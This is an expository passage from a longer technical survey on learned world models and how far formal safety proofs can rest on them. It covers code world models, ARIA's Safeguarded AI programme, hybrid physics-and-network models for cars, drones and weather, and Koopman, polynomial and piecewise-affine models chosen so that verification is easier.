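Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis introduced an early example, WorldCoder, in 2024. Its agent records what happens when it acts, and a language model writes Python programs to reproduce those records. WorldCoder keeps the candidate programs in a tree and uses a randomised rule to choose which one the language model improves next. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), it learns from relatively little data and can adapt to a new environment by editing its code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that planning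 is also efficient, because running the program requires no further calls to the language model. However, *CASSANDRA* (2026) points out that WorldCoder assumes a world without chance and models all of it in a single program.

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the method to games with chance and hidden cards. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the rules in plain English and records of five games. It writes functions that list the legal moves, compute the next state and decide when the game is over. The system turns every recorded move into automatic tests of whether the program predicts what happened. When a test fails, the language model gets the error message and repairs the code. This continues until the program passes every test or the budget runs out. An ordinary search algorithm then uses the program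 to choose moves.

The method produced a correct program for each of the five games without hidden information, and the resulting player beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, choosing moves directly, in all five. Over all ten games, four of them invented for the experiment, it won or drew level in nine. The games with hidden information were harder to model:

| Game | Calls to the language model | Tests passed on training games | Tests passed on new games |
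|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 4.4 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Quadranto (new) | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Bargaining | 23 | 100% | 98.3% |
| Hand of war (new) | 144 | 100% | 98.1% |
| Gin rummy | 500 | 78% | 75% |

Lehrach and colleagues attribute the failure on Gin rummy to the game's intricate, multi-stage scoring. For a safety proof, Bargaining and Hand of war are more worrying, because their programs passed every training test and still got almost 2% of new transitions wrong.

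These results also depend on records that reveal the hidden cards after the game. Records of the physical world rarely include such hidden information; a car's log doesn't contain the true friction of the road. Without it, the system can only guess the hidden information, run the program on the guess and check that the result matches what the player saw. For Bargaining, such guesses passed all the training tests, but only 67% of them were right on new games.

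### Many small rules

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, replace the single program with hundreds of small ones. One might contain the rule that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing "left" on a platform gives a speed of −2. Each program assigns probabilities to the features it covers and is neutral about the rest. The world model multiplies these probabilities together, after raising each to a power that serves as the program's weight:

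p(next state) ∝ p₁^θ₁ · p₂^θ₂ · p₃^θ₃ · …

Suppose a character's speed must be −2 or 0. One program gives −2 a probability of 80% and has a weight of 2, while another gives it 40% and has a weight of 1. The score for −2 is 0.8² × 0.4 = 0.256 and the score for 0 is 0.2² × 0.6 = 0.024, so the combined probability of −2 is 0.256 / (0.256 + 0.024), or 91%. The system fits the weights to recorded play and deletes programs whose weights are too low.

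PoE-World collected the key that earns the first points in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after a demonstration of under 1,000 frames. It did the same on a rearranged level without a new demonstration. WorldCoder scored no points. PPO, a standard learning method without a world model, also scored none, even after 20 million steps. But on Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, PoE-World averaged −12, while PPO reached 17 after 20 million steps. PoE-World also receives a list of objects instead of an image, and the researchers had to repair the object detector by hand for each game.

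Piriyakulkij and colleagues accept that no program learnable in practice would simulate Atari or the real world perfectly, so their model tends to over-approximate what can happen. This is close to what a proof needs, but the method doesn't guarantee that the over-approximation is sound, meaning that it includes everything that can really happen. The method adds noise so that no outcome has zero probability, and a verifier that had to account for every possible outcome could prove almost nothing. Constraints learned from the same short recordings then rule out some outcomes, but they could exclude something that really happens.

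Programs are also a poor way to represent images. *Code World Model* (2026) describes a system in which a coding agent keeps track of the world's state in code and a learned video model draws it. The braking-car proof similarly uses hand-written equations for the motion and a network for the camera.

### Exact relative to which rules?

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec et al., 2026) provides the clearest evidence that programs avoid accumulating errors. It tests OpenWorld, a tool for building code world models, on three small simulated worlds: a software team's backlog, a shared orchard and a hospital queue. A user describes the state, actions and rules in plain language, and a language model translates the rules into code. OpenWorld accepts the code if it has the right form and runs on test cases without breaking stated conditions. A second language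 model can also review it.

The accepted programs matched the true simulation exactly in all 24 runs of 20 steps. A language model that predicted each state directly matched it exactly in none of them. Even a small chance of error at each step adds up over 20 steps. The programs were also correct for values ten times larger than usual, while a small neural network trained on 10,000 transitions got all of those cases wrong.

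Several of the researchers work for Quome, the company behind OpenWorld. The comparison also favours code, because the worlds consist of a few named quantities with simple rules, and the tests used small language models that run on consumer hardware. Schwoebel and colleagues state that their check certifies that code runs and respects the stated conditions, but not that its rules are correct. With a weak language model, the check accepted every program, though none handled every case correctly.

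*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows how much harm one missing rule can do. It uses a board game with a tiebreak that decides 2.5% of games between random players but about half of games between competent ones. A program without the tiebreak passed every test on random games and was right about at least 98% of the states that a planner examined. But a player using that program scored 40.4% over 4,800 games against an opponent with the true rules, when an equal match would have given about 49.5%.

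If a random game triggers a rule with probability r, then N independent test games all miss it with probability

(1 − r)^N.

A set of 40 test games has a 36% chance of missing the tiebreak rule, and a set of 200 has a 0.6% chance. Aguilar Martín multiplies this probability by the harm that lacking the rule would cause to get the expected harm. Similarly, if one road trip in 1,000 involves ice, 1,000 random test trips have a 37% chance of including none. A capable planner increases the risk by seeking out states that random testing rarely reaches.

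More examples didn't help in this experiment. The language models, from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, correctly coded the rules they were given but never worked out the missing tiebreak, even from examples chosen to show it. Aguilar Martín concludes that they were translating rules rather than inferring them. PoE-World did get usable rules from recorded gameplay, although its language model may already have known the games, which are famous.

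This limits how far the reply to Sutton applies. The exact results come mostly from worlds whose rules people already knew and wrote down, so the AI's contribution was to program them. That could still be very useful for a power grid, where engineers know the physics well but would take years to write it out in full. It helps much less in medicine, where the rules are unknown.

A formal program has an advantage over a network with the same test score, because a verifier can examine all of the program's code and a game designer can notice that the tiebreak is missing. In a smaller game, Aguilar Martín caught a faulty program by replacing one of 2,000 random test games with one played by a trusted planner. However, that planner used the game's true rules, and nobody has the true rules of the physical world.

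### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's programme was a large bet that AI could help write such models. The 2024 thesis proposed that AI systems and human experts would together build an auditable model of a system such as an electricity grid. Other AI systems would search for proofs and train a controller that a verifier could check. The result would be a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI act only within proven limits. ARIA planned to fund the modelling tools, the machine learning and the applications separately.

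In November 2025 ARIA stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable, because many of the abilities it was meant to develop would probably arrive soon "by default". Dalrymple also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have chosen none of the applicants.

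Ammann's version 2.0 of the thesis, from May 2026, moves the £18 million set aside for machine learning to the modelling and proof tools. Ammann also gives a political reason for change, which is that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. An earlier US programme had shown that formally verified software could withstand sustained attack by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter. Such proofs have historically taken far more work as systems grow, but Ammann expects AI to change that.

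ARIA has in effect accepted the bitter lesson for the AI that writes models and proofs, but it still pays people to design the language the AI writes them in. Starting with software also makes sense given the forum debate, because the rules that determine what a program does are already formal. But the decision is based on a forecast about general AI models, so it isn't evidence that they can already write a faithful model of a power grid.

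For climate, epidemics and the economy, where even the causes are uncertain, Ammann suggests that the aim may have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent. Trying to prove an epidemic model consistent could expose contradictions between its parts. But a consistent model can still be wrong about the world, so the proof couldn't establish that a vaccination plan based on the model will keep infections below a stated limit.

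## Can a physical model with a learned correction support a proof?

The braking equation is easy to audit, but it leaves things out, and a neural network can learn part of what is missing. Engineers can add the two together:

dynamics = f + g,

where f is a physical model with a few constants and g is a learned correction, fitted to the errors that f makes. Fitting such a model is called *grey-box identification*. According to *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3*, the name comes from combining a white box (the physics) with a black box (machine learning or statistics). To train g for a drone, for example, *Learning on the Fly* (2025) subtracts the acceleration that the equations predict from the acceleration of the real drone, and a network learns to predict the difference. On the race car described earlier, a model of this kind predicted new data better than either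 the physics or a network alone.

Statisticians usually trace the idea to Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*. Until then, people typically adjusted a model's constants until it fitted the data, and then made predictions as if the fitted model were right. Kennedy and O'Hagan added a term for what even the best constants can't explain:

measurement = model(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise.

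Here x stands for the conditions, θ for the constants, and δ for the *model discrepancy*, which they represented with a Gaussian process. One of their examples used data from a radiation release at Tomsk, Russia.

### Data determine only the sum

Suppose engineers test a car on a dry track and always measure a deceleration of 7.2 m/s². Their physical model includes only grip, and gives a deceleration a that is proportional to the friction between tyres and road. The track also slopes downhill by about 8%, which reduces the deceleration by 0.8 m/s², so the learned correction g should account for the slope. The correct values are a = 8 and g = −0.8, but any a and g that add up to 7.2 fit the tests equally well.

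The engineers then want a prediction for the same slope in the rain, when the road has half the grip. They halve a and leave g unchanged.

| Physics a | Correction g | Predicted deceleration in the rain | Stopping distance from 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (correct) | −0.8 | 3.2 m/s² | 62.5 m |
| 7.2 | 0 | 3.6 m/s² | 55.6 m |
| 6 | +1.2 | 4.2 m/s² | 47.6 m |
| 0 | +7.2 | 7.2 m/s² | 27.8 m |

With a = 0, the network has entirely replaced the physical model. The combined model fits every dry test perfectly, but its prediction doesn't change in rain, when the car needs more than twice the predicted distance to stop.

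A million more dry tests would not help, because every row of the table would fit them all. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) calls the constants and the discrepancy "fundamentally confounded" without assumptions about the form of the model's error. In Kennedy and O'Hagan's method, the initial assumptions about δ can keep influencing the estimated constants no matter how much data is collected.

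One remedy is to make g as small as possible. Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020) do this with APHYNITY, a method introduced in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*. It seeks the pair f and g that minimises ‖g‖, the overall size of the correction, among all pairs whose sum reproduces the recorded motion. They prove that exactly one such pair exists if each possible dynamics has a single nearest member in the family of physical models. The physical models in all their experiments meet this condition.

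The tests used simulated systems, so the true constants were known. Each test gave the method an incomplete physical model.

| System | Missing from the physics | Error in constants, physics alone | Error in constants, APHYNITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacting and diffusing chemicals | The reaction | 67.6% | 2.3% |
| Waves | Damping | 10.4% | 0.3% |
| Pendulum | Friction | 13.2% | 4.0% |

The physics-only errors arise because the constants shift to compensate for the missing term. Adding a network without keeping it small gave an error of 6.4% for the chemicals and less accurate forecasts than APHYNITY. When the physical model was complete, the network's contribution, g, shrank to almost nothing for the chemicals, so the size of g is a useful sign of how much physics is missing.

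However, the smallest correction isn't always the right one. On the sloping track it is g = 0 with a = 7.2, which still underestimates the stopping distance in the rain by 7 metres. The method fails there because a constant slope has exactly the same effect on braking as a loss of grip. It works well for the pendulum because friction depends on speed and the pull of gravity depends on angle, so changing the gravity constant can't reproduce the effect of friction.

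More varied data can determine both a and g. If the engineers also test in the rain and measure 3.2 m/s², they have two equations, a + g = 7.2 and a/2 + g = 3.2, whose only solution is a = 8 and g = −0.8. This assumes that g is the same on both roads. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) recommends using several operating conditions or several kinds of measurement. Experts can also restrict the constants to plausible values, as *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) explains. For example, a tyre engineer would reject a = 0.

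### How a proof uses the sum

A safety proof depends on the sum f + g, so within the tested conditions it doesn't matter how much of the prediction comes from each term. The prediction for the dry track is 7.2 m/s² in all four rows of the table. Tuo and Wu (2017) similarly note in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* that the method can give unreasonable constants and still predict fairly robustly. The split matters if the certificate lists the value of a as an assumption for engineers to check, or if the proof covers conditions in which a changes.

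The proof does need a limit on the error that remains. The verifier works with

next state = f(x, u) + g(x, u) + w, where |w| ≤ ε,

for a state x and a control input u. It treats w as a disturbance that can take any value up to ε at every step, so the model is sound as long as the true error stays within ε in the region the proof covers. The verifier can bound g with the methods for neural networks described earlier, or replace it with a fixed range if the network is too large.

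Suppose that, for the braking car, f gives a deceleration of 8 m/s² and the learned correction is −0.8 m/s², accurate to within 0.3 m/s². The true deceleration is then between 6.9 and 7.5 m/s², so the car stops from 20 m/s within about 400/(2 × 6.9) = 29 metres. Engineers who knew only that the equation left something out might have to assume 5 m/s² to be safe, which would mean allowing 40 metres.

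The network is most useful when its correction varies. On a level road the correction g might be close to zero, so the deceleration would be at least 7.7 m/s² and 26 metres would be enough to stop. A verifier that replaced g with its full range would require 29 metres everywhere.

All of this depends on the 0.3, which a Gaussian-process or conformal bound on the residual could supply if the bound's assumptions hold. Ensemble variance, which *Reduced-Order Models* (Ghosh, 2026) calls "a diagnostic, not a certificate", could not supply it.

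The physical part makes the bound easier to achieve because the network has less to predict. If a network is wrong by 40%, the error is about 0.3 m/s² when it predicts only the correction and 2.9 m/s² when it predicts the whole deceleration. Engineers can also cap the network's output to limit the harm from a wild prediction. But the cap limits only g, while ε concerns the gap between f + g and the real car. On a 15% slope, the true correction would be about −1.5 m/s². The car would then decelerate at 6.5 m/s² and need almost 31 metres to stop, 2 more than the proof allows, even if the network never produced an unusual value.

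Here it is better to include the slope in f, since gravity's effect on a hill has a textbook formula. The learned correction then has to cover only effects that nobody can write a formula for, such as how worn brakes behave when hot.

### Drones with learned corrections

Most proofs about controllers with neural corrections concern drones. Near the ground, a drone's own airflow pushes it upwards, and simple formulas describe this *ground effect* poorly. *Neural Lander* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2018) keeps the standard equations of flight and adds a network trained to predict the force they leave out, using the drone's height, velocity, orientation and motor speeds. The training data came from one flight of about six minutes by an expert pilot. The controller subtracts the predicted force when it calculates how much thrust the drone needs.

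This creates a loop, because the predicted force depends on the motor speeds and the motor speeds depend on the predicted force. The controller therefore predicts the force from the previous motor command and uses that prediction to compute the next command. If the prediction reacted too strongly to small changes in the command, the commands could swing more and more widely. To prevent this, Shi and colleagues limit the network's Lipschitz constant L, which bounds how much its output can change for a given change in its input. During training, they rescale each layer's weights so that the whole network stays within the limit.

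Their theorem states that the drone's position error shrinks exponentially towards a ball of radius

ε / (λ(k − Lρ)).

Here ε is the largest error in the predicted force, k and λ describe how strongly the controller corrects errors, and ρ limits how fast the motor commands change. The theorem requires k to be larger than Lρ. With the made-up values ε = 0.4 newtons, λ = 2, k = 5 and Lρ = 1, the radius is 5 centimetres. The error levels off as it did in the lane-keeping example.

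Shi and colleagues' stability proof assumes that the network's error is at most ε. They support this assumption with evidence that networks tend to generalise well to data much like their training data, but that evidence doesn't establish a bound. The Lipschitz limit doesn't establish one either. A network that always outputs zero has L = 0 and satisfies the theorem, but its error is the entire ground effect. The limit does guarantee that the network can't destabilise the controller through the loop.

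In the experiments, a conventional controller left the drone hovering 13 centimetres above its landing point, while Neural Lander brought it all the way down. On a path that passed low over the edge of a table, Neural Lander cut the height error from 15.3 to 2.7 centimetres. Without the Lipschitz limit, the network sometimes produced outputs that crashed the drone.

In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to changing winds. They modelled the unknown force as a product φ·a. The network φ captures how the force depends on the drone's motion and stays fixed in flight, while the controller continually updates the coefficients a to suit the current wind. They trained φ on 12 minutes of flight data in winds of up to 6.1 m/s. In a wind of 12.1 m/s, the average position error was 8.7 centimetres, compared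 with 21.6 for a conventional controller and 10.1 for the best alternative without a learned model.

O'Connell and colleagues also prove that the position error converges to a ball. The ball's size depends on the measurement noise, on the wind and how fast it changes, and on how far φ·a can be from the true force even with the best coefficients. This last quantity is again unknown. The drone flew through gates with about 10 centimetres to spare in a wind of 3.1 m/s. Proving that it always will would require a numerical bound on the largest error, but the reported errors are averages.

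A third design, in *Neural-ESO* (Zhang, Suganda and colleagues, 2026), does not need to assume a limit on the network's error. It adds an *observer*, a conventional algorithm that compares the drone's expected and measured motion and attributes the difference to a disturbance. The network predicts most of the disturbance in advance, and the observer estimates the rest. The researchers trained the network on ordinary landings and then changed the conditions. The table gives height errors in centimetres, averaged for the landings and root-mean-square for the fast flight.

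| Controller | Ordinary landing | Landing beside a slope | Fast flight near the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10.95 | – | 4.08 |
| Network alone, as in Neural Lander | 2.49 | 3.74 | 5.47 |
| Observer alone | 1.84 | 0.66 | 1.91 |
| Network and observer | 0.37 | 1.53 | 4.09 |
| Both, after retraining | – | – | 0.89 |

In fast flight, the network alone was worse than no correction at all. The network and observer together did worse than the observer alone in both unfamiliar conditions. Retraining on 30 seconds of fast flight solved the problem, but a delivery drone in a sudden gust may not have 30 seconds to collect new data. Each condition had only five trials, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

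The theorem in *Neural-ESO* assumes that the true disturbance changes no faster than some fixed rate. It also requires strong enough feedback, a Lipschitz limit on the network, and a limit, enforced by the software, on how fast the motor commands change. These assumptions suit a safety proof better, because an expert on wind can judge how fast a gust builds up. But the theorem guarantees only that the error *eventually* stays within some bound, so the drone could hit something first. Zhang and colleagues report measured errors but don't calculate the bound for their drone.

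Other recent work on flying robots has focused on performance. *Energy-based Regularization for Learning Residual Dynamics in Neural MPC* (Kübel, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) penalised corrections that conflict with the physics of energy, and reduced the average error by up to 15%. *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight* (2026) matched the accuracy of an earlier learned method with a twentieth of the computation. These figures are measurements, not bounds. The system in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) keeps training its correction online, which helps it adapt, but every update requires a new ε.

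### Learned clouds in an atmospheric solver

NeuralGCM, from Google and its partners, applies the same idea to the whole atmosphere. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) describes a conventional solver that computes large-scale winds, temperature, pressure and moisture from the equations of fluid motion. A neural network adds the effects of processes the solver can't represent, such as clouds and radiation. The network applies the same weights to each vertical column of the atmosphere.

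In earlier hybrids, developers trained the network separately and then inserted it into the solver, which often made the simulation unstable or caused its climate to drift. Kochkov and colleagues instead train the network inside the solver. They run the combined model for up to five simulated days, compare the result with ERA5, and trace the error back through hundreds of steps to adjust the weights, so the network learns from the effects of its earlier corrections.

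NeuralGCM's forecasts were about as good as those of the best models of the time. The physics also seems to have helped with unfamiliar weather. Over the five years after the training period, GraphCast's errors tended to grow each year, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend.

Long simulations were less reliable. With recorded sea temperatures as input, 35 of 37 two-year runs stayed stable to the end, but only 22 of 37 forty-year runs did. When the researchers warmed the sea by 1 or 2 °C, the model reproduced some of the expected changes. At 4 °C its response differed from what was expected, and the warmed simulations also drifted.

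*Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version, holding the average surface pressure constant to keep it stable. With the sea up to 4 °C warmer, global temperature and rainfall changed about as much as in physics-based models, but warming high in the atmosphere and winds in the stratosphere did not match. No measurements exist for an atmosphere above such a sea, so the results can only be tested against other models, which also contain approximations.

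NeuralGCM also shows how data can leave a correction ambiguous. The original network learned the total change in each column's moisture, which determines only the difference between rainfall and evaporation. As with a and g on the dry track, many pairs of values give the same result. According to *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI climate models, newer versions predict evaporation separately, calculate rainfall from the water budget, and are trained to match rainfall data.

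Developers can also limit the network to a single process. *Improved Precipitation Variability in the Community Atmosphere Model* (2026) replaced only the part of a climate model that represents deep thunderclouds, using a network trained on a much more detailed simulation. Rainfall in the original model peaked around midday over many tropical regions, and the change moved the peak to late afternoon, in line with observations. It also greatly reduced errors in light and extreme rain. Such a narrow correction is easier to check against physics, but the paper still describes keeping these hybrid models stable and physically consistent as an open challenge.

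None of these atmospheric studies proves a limit on forecast error, and adding physics doesn't make one easy to prove. A drone's controller keeps pushing errors back towards zero, so a bound on the correction at each moment leads to a bound on the error over the whole flight. Nothing steers the atmosphere back towards the forecast, and small differences in its state grow. Even a trustworthy ε for the learned clouds would therefore give useful bounds for only a short time ahead. Developers can guarantee some properties by construction, such as a constant total mass of air, but the model can still forecast a storm in the wrong place, and a grid operator's proof would need a bound on that error.

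## Which kinds of learned model are easiest to verify?

In most of the proofs described so far, developers train a network for accuracy and then check whether a verifier can handle it. They can instead start by choosing a kind of model for which proofs need little computation, and then fit it to the data as well as its form allows. Simple dynamics also help with the rest of the proof. Kranzlmüller and colleagues found that the size of network they needed for a barrier certificate depended more on how complicated the dynamics were than on the number of variables. However, each kind of model rules out some behaviour that the real system may have.

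### Linear dynamics in lifted coordinates

In a linear model, the next state is a fixed matrix A times the current state. If a set of states is a zonotope, which is a box that a linear map has stretched, tilted or flattened, a verifier can compute exactly where the whole set goes. Multiplying a zonotope by A gives another zonotope, so the bounds don't get looser with each step as they do for a general network.

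Few real systems are linear, but some become linear with extra coordinates. Naderi, Hafez and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Reachability of Nonlinear Lipschitz Systems via Koopman Operator Embeddings*, give an example that, without its control input, is

x₁ → μx₁ and x₂ → λ(x₂ − x₁²).

The x₁² term makes the system nonlinear. Adding y = x₁² as a third variable makes all three equations linear, because y becomes μ²y at each step and x₂ becomes λ(x₂ − y). The new equations still describe the original system exactly. Such models are called Koopman models, after Bernard Koopman, who published the underlying theory in 1931. Developers either choose the extra coordinates themselves and fit A by least squares, or train a neural encoder to find them.

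A change of coordinates rarely makes a nonlinear model exactly linear. For example, a car coasting against air resistance slows at a rate cv². If v² becomes a coordinate, its rate of change is −2cv³, so the model also needs v³, then v⁴, and so on without end. The coordinate 1/v works because it grows at the constant rate c, but it is infinite for a stationary car. Naderi and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to choose the best coordinates. Chaotic systems are even harder. Strässer, Worthmann and colleagues (2025), in *An overview of Koopman-based control*, explain that chaos can give the exact linear description a continuous spectrum, which a finite list of growth rates can't reproduce.

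Systems that can come to rest in several places have a different problem. Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023) prove in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets* that, under mild conditions, a continuous lift that makes such a system exactly linear must give all the resting places the same coordinates. For example, suppose a ridge separates a safe valley from a flooded one. A ball released anywhere on the safe side, however close to the top, ends at the bottom of the safe valley, but a ball placed exactly at the top doesn't move. In a finite linear model, the final state of a run that settles can't jump when the starting state changes slightly, so the bottom of the safe valley and the top of the ridge must share the same lifted coordinates. The same argument applies to the flooded valley, so a proof in those coordinates can't be used to distinguish a safe ending from an unsafe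 one.

Liu and colleagues also show that lifts learned from data approach this collapse as the data become denser. Developers can avoid the collapse by fitting a separate model to each valley, or by keeping the original variables among the coordinates. The second option keeps the valleys distinct, but the theorem then implies that the linear model is wrong somewhere.

### How fast, and how certain?

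This can greatly reduce computation. In *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2026) compared a Koopman model with their earlier method, which bounds the nonlinear system directly. Over T steps, the direct method must bound 2T nonlinear functions, one for the dynamics and one for the controller at each step. The Koopman model requires bounding only two for any given step, the encoder at the start and the decoder at the end.

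| Simulated system | State variables | Steps | Koopman model | Direct method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 3 | 100 | 0.32 s | 52 s |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 100 | 0.40 s | 60 s |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 200 | 0.68 s | 2,153 s |

The Koopman bounds were also tighter in all three cases, but the times leave out training. The direct method's bounds are certain if the equations are taken as given, while the Koopman bounds hold with 99% probability. Nath and colleagues measure the model's error on 100 recorded runs and widen the reachable set by a conformal bound on that error. With 100 runs and a 1% failure rate, that bound comes from the run with the largest error. The bound applies only to tasks drawn from the same planner.

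The method also computed a set for a simulated swimming robot with 28 variables over 400 steps, at 95% confidence, and the computation took 21 seconds. The set is probably too wide for many purposes. If the reported log-volumes are natural logarithms, its average side is about 3 units long, compared with 0.03 for the 12-variable drone, although the variables mix different units.

In older results, the time needed to verify Koopman models varied greatly from case to case. Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems after Koopman Operator Linearization*, tested systems of three to seven variables, lifted to between 70 and 131 coordinates. For a seven-variable biological model, their method took 0.6 seconds when the unsafe region was far away and 179 seconds when it was close. Flow*, an established tool that works on the nonlinear equations, took 261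 and 239 seconds. In one steam-engine governor case, Flow* was three times faster. The Koopman models were off by up to 5.8%, and the proofs covered only those models. For a system known only from data, Bak and colleagues did not expect a guaranteed error bound to be possible.

Naderi and colleagues try to provide one. They bound the error at a new state using the errors on recorded runs plus an allowance for the distance to the nearest recorded state, scaled by a Lipschitz constant. On a small real racing car with three state variables, this gave much tighter reachable sets over long horizons than an earlier data-driven method. However, they estimate the Lipschitz constant from the same data, which could miss something like the oil patch described earlier, and their theorem assumes that the error sets are large enough.

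Another shortcut uses an eigenfunction, a coordinate that the system multiplies by a fixed factor at every step. If the factor is 1.01 and the unsafe region begins at twice the starting value, the system needs about 70 steps to reach it. *Data-driven Reachability Verification with Probabilistic Guarantees under Koopman Spectral Uncertainty* (2025) derives probabilistic bounds on such times but leaves uncertainty about the factor to future work. That uncertainty matters because a factor of 1.02 would cut the time to about 35 steps.

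A low average error does not guarantee a low worst-case error. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec et al., 2025) checked a Koopman network that predicts 50 steps of a simple system with known equations. The network's mean squared error was 0.002, so a typical error was about 0.045, but the verifier still found 29 counterexamples with an error above 0.1. It certified the other 99% of the region in under three minutes.

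### Sparse polynomials and sums of squares

SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced in 2016, produces equations that people can read. The user lists candidate terms, such as 1, v, v² and v³. The method fits a coefficient to each by least squares, sets the small coefficients to zero, refits the rest, and repeats until the list stops changing. For a coasting car it might return

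dv/dt = −0.1 − 0.0003v²,

which an engineer would recognise as rolling resistance plus air drag.

If every term is a polynomial, a verifier can use sums of squares, as *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (2025) does to find barriers for learned models. Take the system

dx/dt = −x + y and dy/dt = −x − y³,

and let V = x² + y², the squared distance from the origin. Multiplying out gives dV/dt = −2x² − 2y⁴, which is minus a sum of squares, so V never rises. A run that starts within distance 1 of the origin therefore stays there. The proof covers infinitely many states, and a student can check it in a minute.

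A computer can find the squares by writing the polynomial as mᵀQm, where m lists products of the variables up to half the polynomial's degree, and searching for a matrix Q with no negative eigenvalues. This search is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem, so any local optimum is also a global one. But Q grows quickly, since for n variables and degree 2k it can have as many rows as there are ways to choose k items from n + k.

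| State variables | Rows of Q, degree 4 | Rows of Q, degree 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (braking car) | 6 | 15 |
| 12 (drone) | 91 | 1,820 |
| 45 (four-legged robot) | 1,081 | 211,876 |

The degree can also grow quickly in a model with discrete time steps, because the verifier has to substitute the dynamics into the barrier, which multiplies their degrees. A barrier of degree 4 with dynamics of degree 3 gives degree 12, and Q would then have 18,564 rows for the drone.

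If each variable interacts with only a few others, the large matrix may split into small blocks. *Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning* (2026) uses such blocks to certify a system of coupled oscillators, whereas a general-purpose tool treats the same problem as dense. Rounding may also make a numerical solver's Q very slightly invalid. *LLM2Cert* (2026) has a language model propose certificates, then checks the exact conditions with an automated logic solver and the proof checker Lean.

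A polynomial can't jump, so these models can't represent sudden changes such as a wheel locking or a robot's foot hitting the ground. If the true term is missing from SINDy's list of candidates, SINDy will approximate it with other terms. These may fit the data well but be badly wrong outside its range, because high powers grow fast.

### Flat pieces

A piecewise-affine model divides the states into regions and uses a linear formula plus a constant in each. Every ReLU network is piecewise affine, because fixing which neurons are on and off reduces the network to a single such formula, and the states that produce that pattern form a region with flat sides. Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate (2023) use this in *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* to turn small networks into hybrid automata, which are lists of regions with a rule of motion for each and rules for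 crossing between them. A verifier can then use linear methods inside each region.

Small networks have far fewer regions than possible on-off patterns of their neurons. A network of 16 neurons for a six-variable water-tank model had 16 regions on average, out of a possible 65,536.

Edwards and colleagues compared three kinds of model that approximate known equations. The simplest has a constant rate of change in each region. The smoothest has a single region and uses sigmoid neurons, which have no sharp corners. The figures are averages over repeated runs. The error bound is the sum of the bounds for the separate variables, and the last column gives the time needed to compute bounds on one second of motion.

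| System | Model | Error bound | Time for reachable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test equations, 2 variables | Constant pieces | 1.97 | 16 s |
| | Affine pieces | 0.12 | 4.4 s |
| | Smooth network | 0.08 | 266 s |
| Water tank, 4 variables | Constant pieces | 2.57 | 16 s |
| | Affine pieces | 0.80 | 0.13 s |
| | Smooth network | 0.35 | 30 s |

The simplest model wasn't the quickest to verify, because its large error produced wide sets that were hard to track. Affine pieces look like the best compromise here, although 0.80 is a large allowance for a system whose variables stay between 0 and 1.

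In another test, Flow* took 205 seconds to bound a smooth neural model with two variables. Bounding a piecewise-affine replacement with five neurons took 0.04 seconds, or 18 seconds including training and certification, but required an error allowance of 0.2.

A network's size, as well as its shape, affects how easy it is to verify. When Mathiesen and colleagues certified networks against known equations, a 12-neuron model of a steam governor took 0.2 seconds, and one with three layers of 64 neurons took 69 seconds. The largest system they tried, a spacecraft with seven variables, took 95 seconds with the three-layer design.

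It takes many flat pieces to fit a curve closely. Approximating the braking distance v²/16 between 0 and 20 m/s takes two straight pieces to get within 1.6 metres and eight to get within 10 centimetres. For a function of six variables that curves that much in every direction, a grid with eight pieces along each axis has 262,144 regions.

### Limits on slope, direction and curvature

A Lipschitz limit, like the one that keeps Neural Lander's controller stable, is one restriction that makes proofs easy without making the network small. For example, a network might predict deceleration from speed, with an output that changes by at most 0.1 m/s² for each 1 m/s. Engineers run it at every whole speed from 0 to 20 m/s. Every speed in that range is within 0.5 m/s of one they tested, so if the lowest output was 6.3 m/s², the output is at least 6.25 m/s² throughout the range. The proof takes 21 runs,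 however many neurons the network has. With six input variables, though, a grid with 21 values for each needs 86 million runs, and a network with a low limit can't represent the abrupt change at the edge of an icy patch.

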